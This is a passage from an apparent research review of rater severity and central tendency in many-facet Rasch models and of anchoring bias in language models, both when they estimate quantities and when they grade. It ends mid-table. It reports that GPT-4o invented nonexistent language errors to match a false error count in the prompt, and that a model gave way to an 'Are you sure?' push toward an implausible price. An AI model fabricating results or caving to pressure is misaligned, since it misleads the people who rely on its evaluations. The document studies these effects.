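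Raters are usually checked by how often they agree with each other, but Eckes shows that this can mislead. In his data, 18 trained raters scored essays by 307 people taking a test of German as a foreign language, rating three criteria on four levels. Raters 13 and 16 were the two most severe in the group. They gave the same overall level to 12 of the 20 essays they both scored, one of the best results of any pair, partly because they were severe to a similar degree. Raters 13 and 3 agreed on only 5 of 21, and Rater 3 never gave the lower score. Agreement rates alone might therefore make Rater 3 seem to be the problem.

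Average scores can mislead as well. Rater 14 averaged 3.45 and Rater 10 averaged 3.48, so they look equally severe. But Rater 14 had received better essays. Eckes separated the raters' severity from the quality of the essays and estimated that, with work of the same average quality, Rater 14 would average 3.15 and Rater 10 would average 3.94.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Eckes used the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre set out in 1989. It applies to every pair of neighbouring scores on the scale:

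**ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold<sub>k</sub>**

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the rater gives the score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the score one point lower. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score against the lower one, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The terms on the right side of the equation are in log-odds units, called logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

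Quality describes the work or, in a language test, the writer's proficiency. Criterion difficulty is higher for criteria on which good scores are harder to get. Rater severity is higher for raters who give lower scores. The threshold between two adjacent scores is the point at which they are equally likely, once the other terms are taken into account.

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.5 logits and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, a difference of 1 logit. The scale runs from 2 to 5, with thresholds of −3 for the step to a 3, 0 for the step to a 4 and 3 for the step to a 5. One rater has a severity of 2 and the other −2, which are slightly less extreme than the severities of the most severe and most lenient raters in Eckes's data.

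For the severe rater, 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting each threshold in turn gives log-odds of 2, −1 and −4. A 3 is therefore more likely than a 2, but a 4 is less likely than a 3, and a 5 is much less likely than a 4. For the lenient rater, 1 + 2 = 3, and the log-odds are 6, 3 and 0. The last value means that this rater is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5. Since the four probabilities must sum to one, the log-odds determine them all:

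| Rater | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (2) | 9% | 66% | 24% | under 1% | 3.2 |
| Lenient (−2) | under 1% | 2% | 49% | 49% | 4.5 |

The raters differ by four logits at every step, but the difference in points depends on the essay. Both would give an outstanding essay a 5 and a hopeless one a 2. The simple score formula given earlier uses a constant offset, so it doesn't account for these limits of the scale.

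In practice, analysts know only the scores and must estimate all the terms together. This works only if shared work links the raters. If one group of raters scored one pile of essays and another group scored a second pile, lower scores in the second pile could mean harsher raters or worse essays. In the German test, two raters scored each essay, and another rater linked them all by scoring two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles.

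Analysts must also choose a zero point. Eckes set the average severity of the raters to zero, so a rater with a severity of 2 is two logits harsher than this group's average. He then used the estimates to compute a "fair average" for each rater, which is the score the model predicts when that rater marks work of average quality on criteria of average difficulty. The figures of 3.15 for Rater 14 and 3.94 for Rater 10 are fair averages.

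The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all criteria distinguish strong work from weak equally well. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax both assumptions and let a rater's score depend on the person rated just before. That addition could capture something like anchoring, but it uses the previous person's estimated quality rather than the score the rater gave, so it cannot show whether the rater was influenced by the earlier score or by a comparison with the earlier work.

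### Adding central tendency to the model

The basic version also gives every rater the same thresholds, so it has no term for central tendency. According to Qiu, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *A new item response theory model for rater centrality*, research on rater errors had concentrated on severity and inconsistency and neglected this one. Kuan-Yu Jin and Wen-Chung Wang proposed a remedy in 2018, which multiplies the thresholds by a number for each rater, written ω (omega):

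**ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − ω × threshold<sub>k</sub>**

When ω is 1, this is the basic model. A larger ω pushes the outer thresholds further apart, so work has to be better to get the top score and worse to get the bottom one. A smaller ω brings them closer together and makes extreme scores more common.

Eckes and Jin (2021) applied this version to the same German essays in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*. They estimated thresholds of −2.95, −0.07 and 3.02, and ω values from 0.69 to 1.44. Raters 4 and 18 had almost the same severity (0.03 and −0.20) but different ω values (1.27 and 0.82).

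The effect of this difference is easiest to see with both raters' severity set to zero and the thresholds rounded to −3, 0 and 3. Rater 4's outer thresholds are then −3.81 and 3.81, and Rater 18's are −2.46 and 2.46. For a strong essay, three logits above the criterion's difficulty, Rater 4 gives the top score 30% of the time and Rater 18 gives it 62%. They give the bottom score at the same rates to an essay three logits below. Both raters have an expected score of 3.5 for an average essay, one exactly at the criterion's difficulty, so such an essay cannot be used to tell them apart.

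Rater 1 had the highest ω, 1.44, but was also one of the most lenient raters. Rater 1 gave all 20 essays they rated an overall level of 4 or 5, which looks more like restriction of range at the top than a preference for the middle. The estimate also had the largest standard error of any rater's ω, at 0.30. When all of a rater's scores lie near one end, they provide little information about how that rater uses the rest of the scale, which makes severity hard to separate from central tendency.

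### Why fit statistics can miss central tendency

Before Jin and Wang's extension, analysts usually fitted the basic model and looked for central tendency in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the scores the model predicted. They often used a fit statistic called infit, which is the sum of a rater's squared residuals divided by the sum the model predicts. A value of 1 means that the rater's scores vary around the predicted scores as much as the model predicts. Raters who keep to the middle of the scale seem to vary too little, so analysts took values well below 1 as a sign of central tendency.

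In 2004, Carol Myford and Edward Wolfe used a hypothetical example to show that infit can point to the wrong rater. In their example, a rater scores one person on ten traits, some much harder than others. An accurate rater would give high scores on the easy traits and low scores on the hard ones, close to the model's expected scores, so their infit would be near zero. A rater who gave a middling score on all ten would be far from the expected scores on the easiest and hardest traits, so their infit would be above 1.

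Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, tested how much this matters by simulating 25 raters with preset ω values. The raters scored 1,000 people on two easy criteria and two hard ones. When the easy and hard criteria were two logits apart, infit correlated −.71 with ω, so low infit did tend to indicate central tendency. The correlation was −.04 with a gap of three logits and +.60 with a gap of four. The rater with the strongest central tendency had an average infit of 0.90 with the two-logit gap and 1.45 with the four-logit gap.

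Two other indices worked at every gap. One is the correlation between the model's expected score and the difference between the rater's actual score and that expected score (actual minus expected). A central rater scores strong work lower than expected and weak work higher, so this correlation is negative. The other is the spread of a rater's thresholds when the model estimates a separate set for each rater. The two indices correlated with ω at −.98 and .98, respectively. However, Jin and Eckes generated the scores from Jin and Wang's model, so the simulation shows how the indices perform when that model is correct.

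With real raters the results are less clear-cut, but infit still tracks ω least closely. In the two writing assessments that Eckes and Jin analysed, infit's correlation with ω was −.55 and −.41, compared with −.71 and −.77 for the index that correlates expected scores with departures. Researchers have suggested treating values of this second index below −.30 as a sign of central tendency, but none of the 30 raters had a value that low, although their ω differed considerably. The index may be better for ranking raters than for deciding which of them show central tendency.

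In a speaking test, Jin and Eckes compared the same 31 raters on a three-category scale and a four-category scale. Raters' infit values on the two scales barely correlated (.09), but the standard deviations of their scores had a correlation of .76. The standard deviation can therefore identify a lasting difference between raters, although it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the raters or from the work they received.

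### How large the effects are

Even trained raters can differ a great deal in severity. In the German test, the gap between the most severe and the most lenient rater was 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of proficiency among the people they rated. Rater 16's fair average was 3.00 and Rater 7's was 4.23, so the choice of rater could change the result by more than one level on a four-level scale. The Council of Europe chapter cites many studies in which raters were still far from interchangeable after extensive training.

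Differences in central tendency had smaller effects. When Eckes and Jin added ω to the model, the new proficiency estimates correlated .997 with the old ones. Still, people moved an average of four places in the ranking of 307, and one moved 24. If a university had admitted the top 20, three of the people admitted under the model with ω would not have been admitted under the model without it. Eckes and Jin expect larger effects on longer scales, because four categories leave little room for central tendency.

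Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, reviewed 79 studies of observer ratings in psychology and found that rater bias accounted for an average of 37% of the variance in scores. Bias was negligible when raters recorded something explicit, such as how often a behaviour occurred, but substantial when they had to infer a quality. Training raters reduced bias but did not eliminate it.

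Severity accounts for only part of that 37%, because Hoyt and Kerns combined two kinds of bias. One is differences in how raters interpret the scale, which include severity. The other is differences in how raters evaluate the same person, which arise when one rater thinks more highly of that particular person than another rater does. Subtracting a constant from a rater's scores cannot remove this second kind.

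### Middling scores and middling work

George Engelhard's 1994 study of a writing test in Georgia shows that central tendency can be hard to recognise. He found that about 80% of the scores that 15 raters gave to 264 compositions were in the two middle categories. He interpreted this as central tendency, but perfectly accurate raters could produce the same figure. If the quality of the compositions follows a normal distribution and the outer categories begin 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, 80% of the compositions belong in the middle categories.

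Scores may be close together because the rater avoids the ends of the scale or because the performances are similar in quality. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because more scores of the same kind won't separate the two explanations. Jin and Eckes therefore define central tendency as giving scores that are less spread out than the quality of the performances warrants. A standard deviation of 0.8 isn't evidence of central tendency until one knows how much the performances differ.

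Overuse of one score is easier to detect when the essays vary in quality. A rater who gives a 3 to thirty ordinary essays may be right every time, but one who also gives a 3 to an excellent essay and an incoherent one is not using the scale properly. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs independent evidence that the essays differ in quality, such as scores from other raters.

Having several raters score the same work shows which of them are more severe or stay closer to the middle of the scale than the others, but it doesn't reveal a habit they all share. The same is true of a panel of language-model judges. Eckes and Jin had no expert rater to use as a reference, so they set the average ω to 1. If every rater had avoided the end points to the same degree, the estimated thresholds would have moved further apart, and no rater's ω would have changed. The raters in Georgia could all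 have had a strong central tendency without any of them standing out.

Detecting a shared habit therefore requires a reference from outside the panel, such as benchmark examples scored by experts. Jin and Eckes warn, however, that sets of expert scores are usually small, and that the people who assemble them may have chosen certain levels of performance in advance. A set with few very good or very bad pieces provides little evidence about how a rater uses the ends of the scale. The experts may also share the raters' habits.

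Survey researchers have no reference against which to check a person's opinions, so they look for response styles across unrelated items. A person may really have a moderate opinion on one subject, but moderate answers on 20 unrelated subjects are more likely to reflect a response style. This inference is plausible but not certain, since some people are moderate about most things.

Halo raises the same problem. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, distinguish scores that are similar because the criteria really are similar from scores that are similar because a general impression influenced them all. A student who organises an essay well may also choose words well, so a high correlation between the two scores is not enough to show halo. Stronger evidence would be a rater giving nearly equal scores on both criteria to essays in which the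 two qualities differ, such as well-organised essays with poor vocabulary.

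## Tests of anchoring when language models estimate quantities

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to compare a quantity with a number and then estimate the quantity, and researchers can give a language model nearly the same task. Suri and colleagues gave such a task to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and a group of people. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports that the models' answers shifted with the anchor much as the people's did.

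In 2024, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun gave high and low hints to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Valencia-Clavijo, the stronger models followed the hints more consistently, the weaker ones gave more variable answers, and simple changes to the prompt did little to prevent anchoring.

Those models are now far out of date, and the study left open the harder question of whether moving towards a hint is a bias. Huang, Bie and colleagues note in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) that the study's hints included facts and expert opinions. A person who doesn't know an answer should move towards an expert's figure, so a model that does the same isn't obviously biased.

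### A hundred questions for eleven models

Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 questions, SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted the questions from a few examples, and people checked and refined them. Sixty follow the classic procedure. For example, the model first answers in one word whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then gives its own estimate with that exchange still in its context. The other 40 put an unrelated number before the question and don't ask for a comparison. "The slot machine stopped on 114" might come before a question about the weight of a pelican.

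Eleven models answered each question 100 times in each condition, except Qwen3-235B, which answered 30 times. For the 60 classic questions, Huang and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 15% of the answers and computed the anchoring index from the medians. The index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B. It was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, had the lowest values.

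Huang and colleagues put the human range at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor at least as much as people do. But five of the eleven models were below 0.4, including GPT-4o and both reasoning models. The averages are also too high, because they use the absolute value of each question's index. If estimates moved towards the anchors on one question (an index of 0.2) and away from them on another (−0.2), the average would be 0.2 instead of 0.

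The measure for unrelated numbers is the average relative difference, in either direction, between answers with and without the number. It has a similar fault, because a model's sampled answers differ even when the prompt hasn't changed. If the answers vary around the same mean with a standard deviation of 20%, two of them will differ by about 23% on average. Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if this difference is at least 20% and a significance test is also positive. Trimming the extreme answers reduces the problem, but the significance test is the main protection against it. By this standard, unrelated numbers anchored Qwen3-235B on 5% of the questions and Llama-3.2-1B on 68%.

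Some of the questions are also unsuitable for measuring bias. Jhang (2026), who reused the set in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, rejected 24 of the 60 classic questions, including 19 that had no factual answer because they asked about matters such as preferences, bargaining and compensation. If no figure is correct, it is hard to say that an anchor biased the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1's low index also calls for some caution because that model drafted the questions.

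### Changes in the probabilities behind an answer

An anchor can change a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. To measure such changes, Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. In the prompt, Valencia-Clavijo stated that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or 65, asked whether a percentage was larger or smaller than that number, and asked for a best guess. Valencia-Clavijo then computed the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%" and took the mean of this distribution.

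The models' training data probably included the original question, about African countries in the United Nations, so Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the overall scores. The other questions were about groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Some used different pairs of anchors, ranging from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, which kept the original gap of 55 but which the models were less likely to have memorised.

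Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B showed robust anchoring, while results for GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and Falcon-RW-1B varied. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the 101 possible answers as independent observations. All the probabilities come from the same two prompts, and the probabilities of neighbouring answers, such as "48%" and "49%", are likely to change together.

Valencia-Clavijo also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Here the contributors were four parts of the prompt: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor. Four parts make only 16 possible prompts, including an empty one, so the anchor's contribution can be computed exactly. It is the average change in the log-probability of an answer when the anchor is added to each combination of the other parts. An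 increase of 0.69 doubles the probability. Strictly, the paper's formula gives a related measure, the Banzhaf value, because it weights all combinations equally. A Shapley value gives more weight to the cases where the anchor is added to none or all of the other parts.

In the models that anchored, this analysis also attributed the change in probabilities to the anchor, although the results varied with the wording of the prompt. This adds only limited evidence, because the anchor was the only difference between the two prompts and any change had to come from it. The values are more useful for showing how much the anchor matters compared with the rest of the prompt.

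### Confident models move less

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied which questions make a model prone to anchoring. They tested six Llama and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments. The models were base, instruction-tuned, or distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs).

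One question asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The prompt contained either no anchor or a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. Owusu and Feldman recorded the probability of each of nine possible answers from 64 to 79, including both anchors. They measured anchoring by total variation distance, the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. If the probabilities of two answers change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1.

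A model's certainty was the highest probability it gave to any answer without an anchor. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the distance was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, depending on the statistical model. Once the analysis included certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference to how well a model resisted the anchor.

Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor lowers the log-odds of the model's preferred answer by 1 on every question. An answer with a probability of 50% drops to 27%, but an answer with a probability of 95% only drops to 87%. The drop is about three times as large for the uncertain answer. Certainty still helps predict which answers will change, but that doesn't show that a confident model processes the anchor differently.

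When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models, certainty predicted resistance much better after post-training, but the individual models differed. For Llama, the estimated effect of certainty was almost the same in the base model (−0.055) and the instruction-tuned model (−0.053), while for Qwen it grew from −0.023 to −0.084.

High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, especially when the model was moderately certain. But the two anchors weren't always equally extreme. For example, Gandhi died at 78, one year below the high anchor and 14 years above the low one. Calibrating the anchors on each model's own answers, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with people, would make the comparison fairer.

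### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in Llama-3.1-8B the anchor has its effect. In this method, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and save its internal values, then run it on a corrupted prompt and replace individual values with the saved ones. If restoring a value brings back the original answer, that value carries information the answer depends on.

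The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers, and not clearly more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that more balanced information in the prompt could dilute it. But the tracing covered only ten questions. We would also expect an early effect if the early layers copied information about the anchor to later positions in the text. The copied information could then keep affecting the answer after the anchor's own position stopped mattering.

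*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) extends this work from individual values to whole circuits, the connected components that carry a signal. It compares the circuits for low and high anchors using attribution patching, an efficient way to rank many components. It also examines whether anchoring appears at the same depth in different model families and in instruction-tuned versions.

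### When following a number is sensible

Moving towards a number is only a bias if the number deserves less weight than the model gives it. Suppose a model treats the anchor as a noisy measurement of the true value and combines it with its own estimate in the best possible way. It should weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Its anchoring index would then be:

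**index = anchor's precision / (anchor's precision + own estimate's precision)**

The index should be 0 for a model that knows the answer exactly and 1 for a model that knows nothing about it. If the anchor and the model's own estimate are equally precise, the index should be 0.5, which is close to the usual human figure. But a number from a roulette wheel has a precision of 0, so it should have no effect, however little the model knows.

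In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 for real facts and close to 1 for invented commodities. Bose notes that the result for invented commodities is consistent with a model making rational use of the only information it has. The index of 0 is not evidence about bias either, because a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman's question may have the same problem, since many models can recall that 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations are African.

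A model may also remember the experiment and act the part of a participant. Bose tested this by telling the model in some prompts which study it was taking part in. In the textbook version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Naming the study had no such effect on anchoring, so role-playing doesn't explain the anchoring results, at least for this model.

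Jhang kept the 36 suitable SynAnchors questions, added 24 new ones, and used 50 of the 60 in the main test. The anchors were the right answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Each prompt described the anchor either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, which a rational estimator should ignore, or as a figure from a reliable source. This design resembles AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that, according to Jhang, separates plausible from irrelevant anchors across different ways of introducing them into the prompt.

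Jhang computed the anchoring index from logarithms, so it compares ratios instead of differences. If the right answer is 300, the anchors are 200 and 450, and the higher is 2.25 times the lower. With anchors that the prompt called random, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchor were about 2.15 times those after the low one, so it almost copied the anchors. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.039, and the two sets of estimates differed by about 3%.

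Anchors barely changed the estimates of the newest models in the study. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices for random anchors, and Sonnet's was not statistically significant. But Jhang ran no confirmatory anchoring tests on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because they had answered too many of the questions correctly in a pilot. These results are reassuring about easy factual questions, but they provide little evidence about how the newest models respond when they are unsure.

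### Error counts and prices

Models can also anchor on a number when the prompt contains the evidence they need. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages with three to seven errors each. Yang told the models in some prompts that the passage had two more errors than it did, and in others that it had two fewer.

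GPT-4o's average count differed by 3.74 errors between the two prompts, which gives an anchoring index of 0.94. The index was 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the tiny Gemini shifts were statistically significant, so the p-values alone reveal little of the difference between the models.

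Some models invented errors to reach the number in the prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated that there were six, it listed the same error and five that didn't exist, including four imaginary spaces before punctuation marks.

Yang doesn't claim that this effect is anchoring in the psychological sense. The model is given the number as a fact and told to find the errors, so it may simply be following instructions. Either way, the effect can distort an evaluation. In a second experiment, giving models the true count raised a score based on the number of errors by 0.22 on average, but raised a score based on the corrections by only 0.04.

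Anchors in pricing tasks have had smaller effects. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, five models answered a pricing question 20 times with each of two anchors. The anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer in every run, so repeating the question added little information. Even when the answers vary, 20 runs of one model on one question only show how that model answers that question, whereas answers from 20 people could be used to estimate how much an anchor moves people in general. Researchers would need more questions and different wordings to estimate how much anchors affect a model in general.

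A negotiator can also use an anchor deliberately. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told language models playing sellers to anchor buyers that were also models, and found that models are susceptible to this tactic, much as people are. However, a seller's price gives some information about what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer has some reason to respond to it.

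The timing of a suggested price can also matter. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude and found the largest effect when a user followed up with "Are you sure?" Claude often replaced its recommendation with the suggested price, even when that price was implausible, while ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously. This looks more like giving way to pressure than anchoring, because the model had already made its estimate.

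### One model, several indices

These results are easier to compare when the indices are side by side. Bose uses 0.49 as the human baseline.

| Source | Anchor | Model | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Number in a comparison question | GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| | | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 0.61 |
| Bose | Anchor for a real fact | gpt-oss-120B | 0 |
| | Anchor for an invented quantity | gpt-oss-120B | close to 1 |
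| Jhang | Random number in a comparison question | gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (log scale) |
| | | Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (log scale) |
| Yang | False count of errors | GPT-4o | 0.94 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 |
| *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | Number in a pricing task | GPT-4o | 0.13 |

GPT-4o's index runs from 0.13 to 0.94, and gpt-oss-120B's runs from 0 to about 1. The differences between tasks are as large as those between models, so a single index can't describe how easily a model anchors, just as it can't for a person.

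The answer format can change what a researcher concludes about a model. Jhang also asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. With the same random anchors, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197.

Null results are therefore fragile, and positive results are too. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for eleven biases, using several versions of each prompt. For most of the biases, prompt wording added more uncertainty than random variation did, and many apparent effects failed a conservative test across wordings. Anchoring on factual quantities was weak.

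### How closely models follow the human pattern

Most models that respond to an anchor move towards it, but not always. In the base models Owusu and Feldman tested, at least 92% of shifts went towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% did so after a high anchor, but only 50% to 64% after a low one, where chance would produce 50%. Total variation distance counts every change regardless of direction, so it partly measures instability in the instruction-tuned models.

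Yang's experiment shows why a condition without an anchor is necessary. The passages had about five errors on average, but GPT-5.4 reported about 12 when the prompt gave no number. It reported about seven after the high anchor and between three and four after the low one. The high anchor therefore lowered its count, as expected if the model's counts move towards any number in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported slightly fewer errors after the high anchor than without any number, so its small positive index isn't good evidence that its counts moved towards the anchors.

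**Dose response.** Few of these experiments gave a model three different anchors for the same question. Yang's did, with prompts that stated two too few errors, the true number, or two too many. GPT-4o's count rose by 1.77 from the low anchor to the true number, and by 1.97 from the true number to the high anchor. The relationship is close to a straight line, but the anchors span only four errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether models also respond less and less to an anchor as it becomes more extreme.

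The upward step was larger in all four GPT and Claude models. This agrees with Owusu and Feldman's study, in which high anchors had a stronger effect than low ones, although it may also be easier for a model to add an imaginary error than to leave out a real one.

**Relevance of the anchor.** Models may differ most from people in how much the anchor's relevance matters. People barely respond to a number unless they compare it with the quantity in question, but the slot-machine sentence included no comparison and still changed the probabilities in all six models Owusu and Feldman tested. This fits numeric priming. The evidence from people counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out in models.

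The experiment's anchors were among the nine possible answers, so a model could have shifted probability to an anchor merely by repeating it. If numbers near the anchor also became more likely, that would look more like human anchoring, but the total distance doesn't distinguish the two. Probabilities can also reveal shifts too small to appear in a stated estimate, which is all that most human experiments record. A fairer comparison would have people read the same two sentences, since a number in a two-sentence prompt is more prominent than one on a football shirt.

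Jhang's comparison of random and reliable sources tests relevance more directly. The models differed in how much the source mattered, with no common pattern. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 for random numbers is much higher than the 0.36 in the original wheel experiment, but the two studies used different questions and scales.

Models resemble people most clearly in that both move less toward an anchor when they are surer of the answer. The evidence in people mostly concerns knowledge, which usually brings confidence with it. Owusu and Feldman could separate knowledge from confidence in models because they had a probability for every answer, and they found that confidence mattered rather than knowledge. A researcher could test whether people who are confident but wrong also move less.

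Lou and Sun found that telling a model to ignore the hint was not enough to stop it from anchoring, and bare warnings don't help people much either. Huang and colleagues had no more success with general advice to think carefully before answering. Llama-3.1-8B's index went from 0.39 to 0.37, and Qwen2.5-7B's went from 0.46 to 0.47. Asking Qwen to improve its first answer raised its index to 0.56.

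Their most successful prompt, which had the model first set out a standard for its answer and then rethink the question, lowered the index to 0.31 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. But Qwen anchored on 50% of the unrelated-number questions, up from 35%, so the prompt didn't reduce both kinds of anchoring.

Longer reasoning may be more effective. Reasoning models had the lowest indices in Huang and colleagues' study, and Jhang notes that Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But reasoning models differ from the others in other ways too. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and may know more of the answers. A better test would vary one model's reasoning effort on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, but it knew too many of the answers at either setting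 for a proper test of anchoring.

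## Anchoring when a language model grades: earlier scores and other numbers in the prompt

A model may remember the answers to many estimation questions, but not the right grade for a new essay. It may therefore be less sure when it grades, and unsure models move further towards an anchor. Scoring prompts also often contain several numbers. In some applications, for example, a model revises its work until a judge passes it, and the score for the last attempt stays in the prompt when the judge grades the next one.

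### A failing score from an earlier attempt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this case with 20 texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, which were meant to be competent but not exceptional. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5 under three versions of the prompt, with 4 as the pass mark.

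- No metadata: the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- Revision notice: the prompt also stated that the text was a revision.
- Prior score: the prompt contained the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The text never changed, so the prior score carried no information about it, but the prompt presented the score as genuine. The prior score was always below the pass mark because a text that passes would not come back for another attempt. Each model scored each text 100 times with each prompt at four temperatures, settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

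The table compares the prior-score prompt with the prompt without metadata.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
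| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower, two of them only barely. The intervals reflect how much the effect differed between texts, so Claude's wide interval means the prior score mattered much more for some texts than for others. The rises in pass rate for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. None of the eight is a current frontier model, and the results show no simple trend with size that would predict how newer models behave.

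Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lowered their scores by similar amounts, but Qwen's pass rate fell almost three times as far, because the change in pass rate depends on how many scores lie just above 4. The models rank differently again by standardised effect, which was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, at −0.71 standard deviations, and only −0.44 for Claude, whose scores varied more.

Part of the drop might occur because a text that would otherwise get a 5 can only go down. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged at least 3 and below 4.5 without metadata. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23, so the limit at 5 can't explain the whole drop. The effect was weak for code reviews (−0.05) and stronger for the other three kinds of text (−0.28 to −0.34). Temperature made little difference.

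### From "5" to "4"

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined how the probabilities changed for one piece of creative writing, chosen because GPT-4.1 had shown a strong effect on it. The piece's mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Almost a third of the drop came from telling the model that the text was a revision.

Without metadata, the probability that the score began with "5" was 93%, and the probability of "4" was 7%. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of a prior score matters but its size doesn't. Llama-3.2-3B showed the pattern faintly, and two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

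But looking only at the first digit of a score can hide a dose response, because 4.2 and 4.8 both begin with "4". GPT-4.1's mean of 4.36 implies that it was using decimals. When Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at whole scores for another text, a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for every one-point increase in the prior score, an anchoring index of 0.27. So even GPT-4.1 doesn't show the threshold pattern on every text.

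### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

The study also used the summary to test two changes to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence from the text, before scoring. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The study ran each version 100 times without metadata and 100 times with each of four prior scores, from 1.0 to 3.9.

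| Prompt | Mean without metadata | Mean with a prior score | Change | Rise per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
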